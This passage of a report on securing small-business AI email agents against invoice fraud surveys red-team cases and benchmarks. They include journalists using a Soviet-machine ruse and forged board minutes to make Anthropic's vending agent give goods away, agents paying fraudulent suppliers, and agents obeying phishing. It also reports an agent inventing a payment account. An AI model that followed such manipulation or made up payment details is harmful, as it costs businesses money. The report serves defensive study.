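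The same agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Its training covered obviously harmful requests, but a request for a lower price looks harmless. Anthropic suspects training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree.

For a time, the agent told people to send their payments to an account it had made up, an error no customer had tricked it into making. A firm that lets an agent write its invoices should therefore have ordinary software fill in the bank details.

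### A manager with the same weaknesses

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what each item had cost, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also required it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Loss-making weeks became rare, and Anthropic counts these required checks among the most effective changes. The agent still could not pay for purchases itself and had to go through a person.

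Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds, and doubled store credits. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. A small firm that has one agent approve another's payments could have the same problem, especially if both rely on the same email.

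Unsupported claims could still mislead the agent. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee said that their whole part of the company had voted for one suggestion. The agent accepted this without evidence, and later announced that a member of staff had been elected the actual chief executive. Anthropic had added no special defenses against such claims.

Part of the financial improvement may have come from a change in customers' behavior. Anthropic says it helped that staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, so the agent probably faced fewer such attempts in the second phase.

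### Forged board papers at the Wall Street Journal

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom test both versions. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, describes the three-week trial in an article that To Vima republished. The first version started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a purchase without asking, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

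The agent followed its rules while only a handful of people used it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a period of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, so it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

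A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so either somebody approved the purchase or the limit didn't work. In both cases the limit gave the shop little protection.

The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive agent, refused price cuts for a while. Then the reporter behind the Soviet story produced a PDF describing the shop as a public-benefit company whose mission included fun for the Journal's staff. She added forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's authority and stopping all sales for profit. The two agents discussed the documents and accepted them, although the only evidence for the board's decision came from someone who wanted the prices removed. Everything was free again.

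Anthropic and Andon Labs think the agent may have lost track of its goals because its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had filled up. The model also had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude. The joinery's agent would have less conversation to process, but a forged letter about new bank details is much more believable than a board resolution about snacks.

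### Dishonest businesses in simulated markets

Customers in Anthropic's shop deceived an agent that was selling, whereas invoice fraud targets buyers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested buying agents in a simulated market. They chose restaurants and building contractors for imaginary customers, while other agents represented the businesses. Some businesses advertised with false awards, invented reviews or frightening claims about rivals. Others used one of two prompt injections.

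Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent almost no extra payments to the manipulators. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, and their average payments to the manipulators were usually below 1.0 out of a possible 3.0, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, often sending all of their payments to manipulators who used injections. The two small models also paid more to businesses with false awards and reviews, which contained no commands.

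Every model strongly favored the first offer it received, choosing it between 60 and 100 percent of the time. Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that reached 100 percent in some cases, so its resistance to false advertising can't have come from comparing the offers carefully.

Other simulations had agents buy stock from dishonest suppliers. Andon Labs included such suppliers in Vending-Bench 2, its simulation of a vending business. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *E-Commerce Bench*, ran 18 models through a simulated year of online trading, five times each. Each run started with 100,000 yuan, and about a quarter of the 576 suppliers were fraudulent. Every model paid some of them:

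| Model | Share of order spending paid to fraudulent suppliers | Average final assets, in yuan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.12% | 259,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.46% | 805,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.48% | 1,431,000 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 20.11% | 1,100 |

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. It could still earn the most because the simulated cheats either charged a price within the normal range or delivered most of the goods. An owner who judged the agent by its profit might not notice the losses. A criminal who changes an account number delivers nothing, so the joinery would lose the full amount of the bill if its agent were as careless.

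The agents almost never fell for suppliers who demanded a membership fee, paying only three times in the whole experiment. More than half of the money that went to fraudulent suppliers paid for defective lots. The sellers of those lots wrote like honest suppliers, so the agents could not have identified them from their messages before the goods arrived. The agents often ordered from these sellers again, partly because the simulation, unlike a real delivery, never showed which supplier had sent a bad lot.

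The ranking is rough because the share lost to fraud varied widely between runs. For 15 of the 18 models, its standard deviation was larger than its average.

### Plain phishing in a working inbox

Several tests in 2026 put agents in a position closer to the joinery's. In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the security company Varonis connected OpenClaw to a Gmail inbox full of invented company data and sent it four phishing emails, none of which relied on hidden instructions. Varonis tried two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with two sets of instructions. The stricter set told the agent to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

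In two of the emails, the sender posed as a colleague but wrote from an outside Gmail address, asking for system passwords in one and a customer list in the other. The agent sent both, even under the strict instructions. The list contained contact and contract details for 247 customers, which would be useful to someone planning invoice fraud.

The agent did better when the danger was technical. It investigated a fake timesheet app that requested access to a Google account and stopped before granting it. With ordinary instructions, it followed a link to a fake gift card and entered made-up details before it recognized the fraud, but with strict instructions it blocked the email.

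A much larger test found that instructions helped a great deal. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes 30 workplace scenarios in which eight models had simulated email, a browser and a password store. 1Password, which sells password managers, ran each scenario three times without special guidance and three times with about 1,200 words of general security advice. It counted a critical failure when an agent's action would have leaked passwords, lost money or compromised a system.

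In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) varied the standing instructions more widely, using 11 models and ten sets of instructions in 220,000 evaluations. The models had to decide whether the link in an email was safe to follow.

| Test | Without a security instruction | With one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meller: average safety score per model | 35–92% | 95–99% |
| Meller: critical failures in 720 scenario runs | 287 | 10 |
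| Varonis: two emails posing as a colleague | Failed both | Failed both |
| Litvak: phishing that GPT-4o mini let through | 97% when told to be efficient | Under 1% when told to put security first |

Some of these gains are probably smaller in practice. 1Password wrote both the scenarios and the advice, so the advice may fit those scenarios unusually well. In Litvak's test, an agent could also lower its miss rate by blocking legitimate mail. Once he penalized false alarms, only 4 of the 110 combinations of model and instructions still looked worth using.

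Meller's results also suggest that the advice helps by getting the agent to check web addresses sooner. Without the advice, Claude Opus 4.6 typed a real password into a fake login page and only afterward explained correctly why the address was false. The advice included an instruction to check addresses before opening them.

Agents that do well on old phishing emails can still fail on new ones. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested six agents on phishing emails from public collections, and all six caught every email. They then tested the agents on emails adapted to how agents respond, excluding any that tried to override the agent's instructions. In 180 trials, the agents missed 51 of these emails and complied with 21.

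The researchers counted an email as detected only if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed, so a miss is not always dangerous. For example, an agent that wrote back to ask who the sender was would be counted as missing the email. Claude Sonnet 5 detected every adapted email, including those written for other models. But in a further test of nine agents, four detected fewer than 10 percent of the emails and complied with more than 45 percent.

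Agents missed fraudulent emails that seemed to continue existing work more often than urgent ones. The false email to the joinery, for example, arrived in an existing thread about a real order. Staff training often warns about urgency, so an owner who simply copies that advice into an agent's instructions may leave out the harder cases.

These results don't show whether agents are easier to deceive than people. Varonis considers agents better than people at spotting technical tricks and worse at noticing a colleague's odd behavior, but it didn't send the emails to any people. Litvak cites studies in which 9 to 20 percent of people fell for simulated phishing. His 97 percent figure can't be compared directly with those results because it comes from one of the worst combinations of model and instructions, on emails he chose to be difficult. A fair test would give the same emails to a bookkeeper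 and an agent with the same access to the firm's records.

### What the agent would need to know

A prompt injection filter won't catch a false notice that the shop's timber supplier has changed banks, because the notice contains no injected instructions. The supplier could send a real notice with exactly the same wording, so a detector that reads only the text must either let the fraud through or block the real notice too.

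Better instructions can't supply the missing fact either. Litvak's most successful instructions told models to compare the sender's domain with the domain in the link. With them, models caught as much as 93.7 percent of the phishing, with false alarms on 3.8 percent of honest emails. The instructions lost up to half of their effect when the criminal controlled both domains. The models had usually followed them correctly, but matching domains did not prove that the sender was honest. Litvak calls the failure "informational, not instructional" and recommends giving agents outside sources, such as a lookup of a domain's age.

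For business claims, the useful sources are mostly the firm's own records:

| Claim | What the agent could check | What could still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier has changed banks | The account the firm paid last time | The record shows a change, but not whether it is genuine |
| The firm owes this amount | The order and the delivery record | A correct bill with a false account number |
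| The owner has approved it | Approvals in the firm's own app | An approval from a stolen login |
| The sender is a colleague | The staff directory and full email address | A message from a stolen mailbox |
| This is the usual price | The agreed price list | A price that was too high from the start |

Checking the sender's email address would have exposed the false colleague in Varonis' test, but it would not have helped an Australian construction firm in 2024. ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026) reports that the firm paid A$900,000 on an invoice sent from a supplier's genuine address, after criminals broke into the supplier's system and changed the account details. The firm's bank recovered most of the money.

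Matching bills with orders has a similar gap. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes a task in which an agent must compare six supplier invoices line by line with orders and delivery records, and post only those that match. This check would catch a bill for timber that never came, but not the bill the joinery paid.

A bill can be dishonest even when it lists the correct account. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) gives the example of a supplier with the right domain and account that delivers a real service but charges 30 percent more than its listed price. An agent that has the price list could catch the overcharge, but an agent that only looks for signs of an attack would find none.

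The sender also must not be able to alter the records. If the joinery's agent copies new bank details from an email into the supplier's record, a later check of the invoice against that record will show a match. A phone call to the yard avoids this problem.

### Pranks, paid tests and crime

The newsroom trial is good evidence that an agent can act on a forged document, but poor evidence of how often one would, because neither Anthropic nor Stern counted the failed attempts. The journalists could also write as often as they liked in a company chat, where the agent had reason to treat them as legitimate customers. A stranger who emails the joinery starts with less trust and may not get the chance to send 140 messages.

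The testers also had no need to hide, so they could enjoy the free goods openly and tell everyone how they had done it. A criminal would avoid a request as conspicuous as making everything free, but would have to move stolen money through bank accounts, which is harder than taking snacks from a refrigerator. A criminal would also have a reason to continue for as long as the method made money, whereas Anthropic's staff lost interest after several months.

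The professional tests involve more realistic requests but no real losses. Varonis published four emails and sells protection against the problem it found. Tan and colleagues scored the actions an agent chose and the replies it drafted, without carrying any of them out. These two tests, like Meller's and Litvak's, mostly concerned passwords, links and company data, so none of the four shows how often an agent would accept a supplier's new account number.

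## Protections built into email services and agents

A small business's email service screens each message and may block it before the firm's AI agent can read it. The agent's software may then remove suspicious text, restrict what the agent can do, or ask a person to confirm an action. Some of these protections come with every small-business subscription, others cost extra, and a few work only if someone at the firm sets them up.

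### Checking who sent a message

Email originally let anyone write any address in the From line. Three standards now make forgery harder. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature that the receiving server uses to check which domain signed the message and whether anyone has changed it since. DMARC requires at least one of those checks to pass for the domain in the From line, and lets the domain's owner publish a policy for mail that fails.

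Microsoft and Google check incoming mail against all three standards by default. To publish the joinery's own records, someone has to add a few lines to its domain settings. This mainly protects the joinery's customers, because it makes it harder for criminals to send them false bills in its name. The joinery's protection against false bills in the timber yard's name likewise depends on whether the yard has published its records. Even then, a DMARC policy may request only reports of forged mail, not rejection.

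The email about the yard's new bank account would pass these checks because it came from the yard's real mailbox. An email from a newly registered look-alike domain could pass them too. Microsoft treats look-alikes as a separate problem called impersonation, and offers settings against it only in Defender for Office 365, its more advanced email security product. An administrator can list the senders and domains that Defender should protect, but an owner who never adds the timber yard's domain gets less protection.

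Filters also check the reputation of servers, domains and links, which is how Microsoft caught nearly all of the loan offers in early 2026. These checks need no setup, but a firm can easily weaken them. Microsoft warns that overly permissive settings, such as lists of senders whose mail always gets through, often let in phishing that its filters would have stopped. An owner might well add a timber yard to such a list because its invoices kept landing in the junk folder. A criminal who later broke into the yard's mailbox would then face a weaker filter.

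### Removing characters that nobody can see

A filter and an agent may work from different versions of the same email. Microsoft says Defender can take a picture of a message and extract the words from it, so it examines roughly what a person would see. This helps against the invisible characters in the loan offers. But an agent usually receives the underlying text, including any invisible characters that other software hasn't removed.

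Microsoft therefore recommends removing such characters before a filter searches for suspicious words and before an AI assistant reads the text. Ordinary mail rarely contains them, so removing them should do little harm. In a packaged product this is the vendor's job, and owners usually can't tell whether the vendor does it. Someone who hosts their own agent would have to add the step.

Cleaning removes only the characters. It may leave in place text that an outsider has hidden through formatting, and it would not remove the visible false amount that Forcepoint's researchers put in a forged conversation.

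### Microsoft's filter and what it costs

In July 2026 Microsoft began adding a filter for prompt injection to Defender. Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a notice to administrators, describes attacks meant to make an AI assistant leak information, list its tools or reveal its standing instructions. Defender classifies matching emails as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them, so neither a person nor an agent finds them in the inbox. Eligible customers get the filter without changing any settings. Microsoft postponed the general release from early September to early October.

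Customers are eligible if they have Defender Plan 2 or the E5 enterprise subscription. Small firms usually buy Business Basic, Standard or Premium, which are cheaper. Premium includes Defender Plan 1. Microsoft (2025) announced a simpler addition for Basic and Standard, which checks for known malicious websites when someone clicks a link. That check would not have helped against the June payroll emails, which had no links.

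A small firm can buy Plan 2 separately at Microsoft's list price of $5 per user a month, or $40 for a firm of eight. Plan 1 is $2 per user. Zhang (2025), in *Introducing new security and compliance add-ons for Microsoft 365 Business Premium*, describes a $10 bundle that combines Plan 2 with protection for logins, devices and cloud apps. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) says that Microsoft's Copilot assistant can read any shared mailbox its user has access to, and concludes that shared mailboxes that receive outside mail should have a Plan 2 license too. If the joinery has one shared address for bills, it would need nine licenses, or $45 a month.

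Finding out that the filter exists is probably a bigger obstacle than the price. Microsoft's price page lists threat hunting, automated investigation and staff training with simulated attacks among Plan 2's features, but not the injection filter. An owner with no security staff could reasonably decide that Plan 2 isn't meant for their business.

Licensing School's *Microsoft 365 packaging and pricing changes for July 2026* reports that firms on any of the three small-business plans can add Copilot Business, which Microsoft launched in March 2026. A firm can therefore give Copilot access to mailboxes that the injection filter doesn't protect. Copilot would still have several protections that Microsoft (2025) builds into its AI products, including Spotlighting and Prompt Shields, two of the defenses that contest entrants faced.

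Microsoft also offers a blunter rule that stops Copilot from using email from outside the firm. According to Office 365 IT Pros, the rule works without Plan 2 and also covers mail that has already arrived. It would suit a firm that only wants help with internal documents, but not the joinery, whose bills all come from outside.

### Google's checks inside Gemini

Google checks for prompt injection mainly inside Gemini, its assistant, rather than when email arrives. Google says that when a user asks Gemini to summarize several emails and one contains malicious instructions, Gemini leaves that email out and displays a notice that it excluded some content for security reasons. The protections are available to all customers of Workspace, Google's business email and office suite, and require no setup (Google, 2025).

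Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five layers of defense in addition to the model's training. Classifiers scan for malicious instructions. Extra text around the email instructs the model to stick to the user's task. Software removes suspicious links from the answer and blocks outside images, which attackers can use to send data out of the firm. Users must confirm some risky actions before Gemini takes them, and they are notified when a defense has been triggered.

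The checks are part of Gemini, so they probably don't protect another company's agent that reads the same Gmail account. Microsoft's quarantine removes the email for every agent that reads the inbox, including one the owner installed without telling anybody. This is an advantage for a firm that uses several tools, if it has paid for Plan 2.

| Protection | Microsoft 365, small-business plans | Google Workspace, small-business plans |
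| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic spam and virus filtering | All | All |
| Testing attachments in isolation | Premium, or $2 per user a month | Standard and Plus |
| Prompt injection filter before delivery | Plan 2, $5 per user a month | None listed |
| Injection checks in the vendor's own assistant | Part of Copilot, which costs extra | All, as part of Gemini |

The Google column is less certain than it looks because Google's *Compare Business editions* leaves the "Gemini AI security protections" row blank for all three small-business plans, with no explanation of what the row covers. The row may refer to extra administrator controls, since Google had already announced the basic protections for everyone.

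Google's process for updating the defenses is clearer than their effectiveness. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tests, paid outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack and add it to a catalog, and software generates variants of it. Google uses the variants to retrain its classifiers and make Gemini more resistant. In urgent cases, it can change a fixed rule, such as which tools an agent may use one after another, without waiting for a new model.

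Google also tests its products with each defense switched on and off, which is the right way to measure what a defense adds. Gavish doesn't publish the results, and the only percentage he gives is a 75 percent increase in synthetic data production. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, but bulk mail probably dominates that total, so the figure doesn't help much in estimating how often a carefully made fake invoice gets through.

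Both companies' filters can also catch legitimate mail. Microsoft advises customers to review how they handle quarantined mail and to tell their security and helpdesk teams about the new category. The joinery's owner would have to remember to check the quarantine. With Gemini, a legitimate bill that triggered a classifier would stay in the inbox but be missing from the summary, so an owner who read only the summary could miss a payment.

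### What one detector caught and what it blocked

Vendors publish little about the accuracy of their injection filters, so the best numbers come from academic work. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) describes a detector for email agents and tests it on attacks from several public collections. The detector uses an email's wording along with other clues, such as whether the email asks for an action the user never requested.

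The test for false alarms used 339 harmless texts worded like attacks. A timber yard writes in much the same style when it asks a customer to ignore its last invoice and cancel an order. One of the detection tests used 1,272 synthetic attacks on agents in nine fields.

| Detector | Harmless texts flagged, of 339 | Attacks caught, of 1,272 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hashmi and colleagues, strict setting | 7 (2.1%) | 2.3% |
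| Hashmi and colleagues, sensitive setting | 94 (27.7%) | 100% |
| Five published detectors, strict settings | 3 to 13 | None |
| GPT-4.1 mini as a judge | 5 (1.5%) | 75.2% |

If two honest emails a day had this kind of wording, the sensitive setting would hold one back about every other day. The strict setting would hold one back about every five weeks, but it missed nearly all of these attacks. It did much better on another collection, so a detector's score depends heavily on which attacks the tester chooses.

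The language model had the best combination of results in this test, but it still missed about 300 attacks. Using it to process every email also costs more than using a simple classifier. Hashmi and colleagues present their own detector as a cheaper option that runs on a local machine. Setting it up from their public code would still require a programmer, so a small firm would depend on a vendor to run a detector and choose its setting.

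A detector trained only on two attack collections flagged 65 percent of harmless but suspicious-looking texts. Adding similar harmless texts to the training reduced that to 0.6 percent. An owner can tell whether a vendor has done this only by noticing how many legitimate emails end up in quarantine.

Detectors also lose accuracy quickly as attacks change. Hashmi and colleagues trained one on the first round of Microsoft's email contest and tested it on the second. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its score for predicting whether an email would make the agent use its sending tool fell from 0.53 to 0.08. Entrants in the second round faced stronger defenses and wrote different emails, much as criminals would once a filter caught their old ones. Attackers who adapt to a particular defense have beaten many published detectors, and SecurityWeek reports that adapting raised the success rate against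 Gemini 2.0's defenses in 16 of 24 cases.

The same experiments seem to support checking the agent's action instead of the email. Once the agent had used the sending tool, the detector scored 0.94 at predicting whether the message was going to the attacker's address, even in the second round. But much of that score may only reflect that most such messages did go to the attacker. The detector scored only 0.63 at ranking the cases by risk, where guessing would score 0.5. A more dependable check would be for ordinary software to compare the recipient's address with a list of the firm's contacts, which requires no prediction.

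### One agent to read and another to act

Unlike a filter, a limit on what the agent can do works even if nobody recognizes the attack. Cheng and Tsao tested such a limit in OpenClaw in March 2026 by dividing the work between two agents. The first reads the email and can only store a summary. The second can send email but receives only the summary.

The summary has fixed fields for the sender, the subject, a short account of the message and any tasks. The first agent has no sending tool, so it can't send anything even if an email persuades it to. The attacker has to get an instruction through the summary and then persuade the second agent to follow it.

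Cheng and Tsao tested this on the 649 contest emails that had beaten a single GPT-5 mini agent, and also tried each half of the design separately:

| Design | Emails that still worked, of 649 |
| --- | --- |
| One agent, no added defense | 649 (100%) |
| One agent with the fixed format | 92 (14.2%) |
| Two agents without the fixed format | 2 (0.3%) |
| Two agents with the fixed format | 0 |

The first row shows 100 percent because Cheng and Tsao had discarded the roughly 97 percent of emails that failed against the single agent. The figure therefore doesn't measure how vulnerable that agent was.

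Selecting the emails this way also makes the defenses look a little better than they are. Reruns in Dziemian and colleagues' competition showed that attacks that worked once don't always work again, so some of the 649 would probably have failed if Cheng and Tsao had run the single agent a second time. If half had failed, a fair baseline would be about 325 emails, and the fixed format alone would have cut successes by a factor of 3.5 instead of 7, though the two-agent result would still be impressive.

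It is less clear what the original successes involved. Hashmi and colleagues counted the submissions in which the agent used its sending tool at all, and their total almost exactly matches the number of first-round successes that Cheng and Tsao started from. Only 0.8 percent of first-round submissions, or about 3,000, met all of the contest's conditions, including the right recipient and the right content. Many of the emails in the experiment may therefore have been based on attacks that made an agent send something, but not what the attacker wanted.

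All 649 emails were written to beat a single agent rather than a pair, and Cheng and Tsao didn't test attacks adapted to the new design. Zero successes in 649 independent attempts would suggest a true success rate below about 0.5 percent for attacks of the same kind. The result can't support a similar estimate for attacks written with the summary in mind.

Such an attack would have had material to use, since 63.7 percent of the summaries in the full design contained some of the injected content. That content had no effect on the second agent in this test, perhaps because the summaries left out the persuasive text around it. Cheng and Tsao also used a simple program to check the summaries for email addresses, fragments of commands and common attack phrases, but they let every summary through so they could count the leaks. A firm that blocked every summary containing an email address would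 lose a lot of ordinary mail, since suppliers put their addresses on their bills.

### A valid summary with the wrong account number

The contest agent's task was to summarize mail, so any email it sent was unauthorized. But the joinery's agent has to enter bills, so the second agent needs the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and perhaps the account number. Suppose the first agent reads the false email about the yard's new account and copies the number correctly into the summary. The format is valid, so the second agent updates the supplier's record, as the owner asked.

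No agent in this example has followed an outsider's command. The two-agent design controls which agent can act, but it can't verify that the information is true. A stricter format wouldn't help much. A field that accepts only digits keeps out instructions, but it would still accept a criminal's account number. Similarly, if hidden text makes the first agent replace €8,650 with €46,200, as in Forcepoint's test, the second agent receives an ordinary number.

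A safer design would keep bank details out of the summary. The second agent would pay only accounts already in the firm's records, and any request to change one would go to the owner. The owner could still approve a fraudulent change, but the joinery rarely needs to change a supplier's account, so there would be few requests to examine.

An owner can't buy the two-agent design as a ready-made setting. In OpenClaw, someone would have to create both agents, assign their tools and make sure the second had no other way to read the mailbox. Most small firms would need a specialist to do this, so they will get the design only if a vendor builds it into a product.

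### The limits Google added to its agents

Google has built some related limits into Workspace Studio, where users create automated tasks called flows without programming. Until August 2026, flows could draft emails but not send them. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) announced steps that let flows send email, along with new controls. Google released these steps to small-business plans as well as large-business ones. Google's *More granular admin controls for Workspace Studio steps and starters* (2026) says steps are on by default, so a small firm has them unless an administrator turns them off.

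New flows get narrower permissions automatically. *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026) gives the example of a flow that sends email and so can't open the owner's files in Google Drive. If hijacked, that flow could still reach everything in the owner's Gmail. For a firm that keeps its bills and bank correspondence there, that covers most of what a criminal would want. Flows that existed before the change keep their old permissions for now.

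While a flow runs, Studio also checks whether it has strayed from its task, and stops it if the cause seems to be a malicious instruction. Quinney gives no success rate. This check would probably not stop simple deceit such as a false bill, because a flow that enters the bill is still doing its task.

Google's small-business plans don't include the more detailed data rules that other customers get, which can block a flow or require a review depending on the data it uses. For commercial reasons, the plans do limit flow runs to 100 a month on Business Starter and 400 on Standard and Plus. This caps how often a hijacked flow could act, but a single run could be enough to send out the wrong file.

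Google's limits do not apply to agents that run on the owner's own computer. For these agents, Microsoft offers software that inspects actions before they happen and can block dangerous ones. As with the two-agent design, the outcome then depends on more than the model's judgment of an email.

### Asking a person first

Small firms are most likely to notice the approval step, because it interrupts somebody. In Studio, a flow that is about to share data outside the firm stops until its owner approves the request, which appears on a separate approvals page. This protection is on by default, but the default will soon be weaker.

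Google's *Require approval for flows* lists three settings: always ask, never ask, and let the user decide. The default is to let the user decide, which for now has the same effect as always asking. Google plans to change this so that users can approve a step permanently. An employee tired of the requests will then be able to end them with one choice. A firm that wants to keep the present protection has to select "Always", but an owner who never opens the administrator's console may not know the setting exists.

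The approval also covers only some actions. The $88,000 invoice in October included an instruction to forward it to an address at the recipient's own company. Forwarding it there wouldn't count as sharing data outside the firm, so this setting alone would not have triggered an approval request. Connections to other companies' software have a separate approval setting, which Google lists as never asking by default because the connections themselves are off by default. An owner who turns them on to link a flow to the accounts should check that setting the same day.

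There seems to be little public evidence on how carefully small-business owners read an agent's requests. Browser warnings are the nearest well-studied case. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that Chrome users clicked past about 70 percent of warnings about a site's security certificate, but less than a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. How people respond evidently depends a good deal on the kind of warning they get.

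Payment approvals would encourage habit because they are frequent and the requests are almost always correct. If the joinery pays 20 bills a week, the owner approves about a thousand a year, and perhaps one of them is false. After several hundred correct requests, the owner might sensibly save time by approving without reading, and would then approve the false one too. Asking for fewer approvals would probably help more than wording the requests more firmly. The agent could pay regular bills to known accounts without asking and stop only for a new supplier, a changed account or an unusual amount. The owner accepts some risk on routine bills in order to give the others more attention. Choosing those limits requires knowledge of the business more than knowledge of security.

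Asking for confirmation is also more useful when the person can check what they are shown. When a user asks Gemini to delete a Saturday's events, it lists the three events it found and asks for confirmation. The user knows their own calendar and can tell whether the list is right, but few business owners could check a supplier's account number that way.

If the owner relies on the agent's summary instead, the approval adds a second person's judgment, but that judgment is still based on the criminal's email. The second agent in Cheng and Tsao's full design ignored the injected content that reached it, but a person deciding on a payment from the same summaries might not.

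An approval screen that shows the old and new account numbers side by side could also label the reason for the change as the sender's unverified claim, to prompt the owner to phone the yard. The bank that receives the money can look up who holds the new account, but the email service and the agent cannot.

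## Bank checks on the payee and who bears the loss

The joinery's bookkeeper entered a new account number under the timber yard's name. The account belonged to someone else, whose name the receiving bank had on file. In a payee check, a bank compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. The check works the same way whether a false email deceived a bookkeeper or an inbox agent, and the firm doesn't have to install anything.

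### Match, close match, no match

The payer enters a name and an account number. The payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank, which compares the name with its records and replies before the payer authorizes the transfer. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists four possible replies:

| Reply | What the payer sees | Example at the joinery |
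| --- | --- | --- |
| Match | Confirmation | The yard's usual account |
| Close match | The name on the account | The owner misspelled the yard's name |
| No match | A warning | The account belongs to a criminal's go-between |
| Not possible | A notice that the check failed | The yard's bank didn't answer in time |

A failed check can also mean that the account doesn't exist or that its holder has opted out, according to Finastra's *Streamlining Financial Transactions* (2025). A failed check on a new supplier account warrants the same phone call as a mismatch.

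Britain's version is called Confirmation of Payee. In 2019 the Payment Systems Regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce it, and later extended the requirement to smaller providers. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), it now covers around 99 percent of transfers over Faster Payments, the system behind most everyday British bank transfers. Since October 9, 2025, banks in the eurozone have had to offer the EU's version, Verification of Payee, free for ordinary and instant transfers in euros.

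Neither check stops the payment. Finance Finland's *Online credit transfers will change on 9 October* warns that a payer who continues after a mismatch accepts full responsibility. A bank that fails to carry out the check properly may have to refund the payer, as McCann FitzGerald's *Are you VOP to go?* explains.

A match shows only that the name and number belong together. Someone who registers a company with a name like the timber yard's may be able to open an account in that name, which the check would then confirm. Still, opening a bank account is harder than registering an email domain. The check also makes bulk fraud harder, because a criminal who impersonates each firm's own supplier needs a different account name for nearly every victim. It would have been less of an obstacle to the sender of the million ServiceNow invoices in August 2026, who would have needed accounts in only one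 name.

The check also depends on where the payer got the name. If an agent copies both the name and the account number from a fraudulent email, they may match, because the email can give the account holder's real name. If the name is only a close match, the bank displays the correct one, and an agent trying to finish its task could enter that name and get a match. An agent should take the name from the firm's own supplier record and stop if the bank returns anything but a match.

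### What happened to invoice fraud

The largest published effect comes from the Netherlands. Rabobank introduced a name check in autumn 2017 and later reported that invoice fraud at the bank had fallen by 70 percent, according to Finextra's *Rabobank and Friss unlock the value of Iban-Name Check for insurers*. The figure appeared in a press release promoting the check, which a Rabobank start-up had developed. Some of the fraud may also have shifted to payments abroad, which the check didn't cover. Strategy&'s *IBAN-name check* describes this shift at an unnamed Dutch bank, where domestic invoice fraud fell significantly.

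British figures cover more banks. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, counts "invoice and mandate" scams, in which a victim means to pay a real supplier but a criminal redirects the money:

| UK invoice and mandate scams | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business cases | 1,818 | 1,217 | down 33% |
| Business losses | £43.6 million | £28.0 million | down 36% |
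| Personal cases | 2,903 | 1,088 | down 63% |
| Personal losses | £25.1 million | £13.3 million | down 47% |

Over the same years, losses more than doubled in scams where victims pay the person they mean to pay, such as a fake investment firm. A payee check can do little about those. This contrast would be expected if the checks worked, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because banks also added warnings and better detection during this period. UK Finance says only that payee checks and warnings "may help". Businesses improved less than individuals, and UK Finance points out that businesses regularly make large genuine payments, which makes a false one harder to spot.

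The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) reported "some evidence" that the check had slowed the growth of some scams. The regulator's press release, *PSR finalises plans for the wider implementation of fraud prevention tool*, made the claim without that qualification. In 2018 the regulator had forecast that the check could prevent about £150 million of losses a year. The consumer group Which? later called this an overestimate.

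*Confirmation of Payee*, by Pay.UK, which runs Faster Payments, reports a 53 percent drop in claims to recover payments sent by mistake or incorrectly. This figure can also mislead, because a drop in typing errors is weak evidence of a drop in fraud.

### When software submits the payment

Banks designed these warnings for a person at a screen. The Dutch Payments Association's *IBAN-Name Check* describes a check that runs while the payer fills in a transfer in a banking app or on the bank's website. If the joinery's agent only prepares bills and the owner pays them that way, the owner still gets the warning.

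An agent that operates the banking site through a browser gets the warning instead. It interprets the warning alongside an email that may contain a plausible reason for the new account. No published tests seem to measure how often agents continue with a payment after a name mismatch. The bank may record that it warned its customer, even if only the agent saw the warning.

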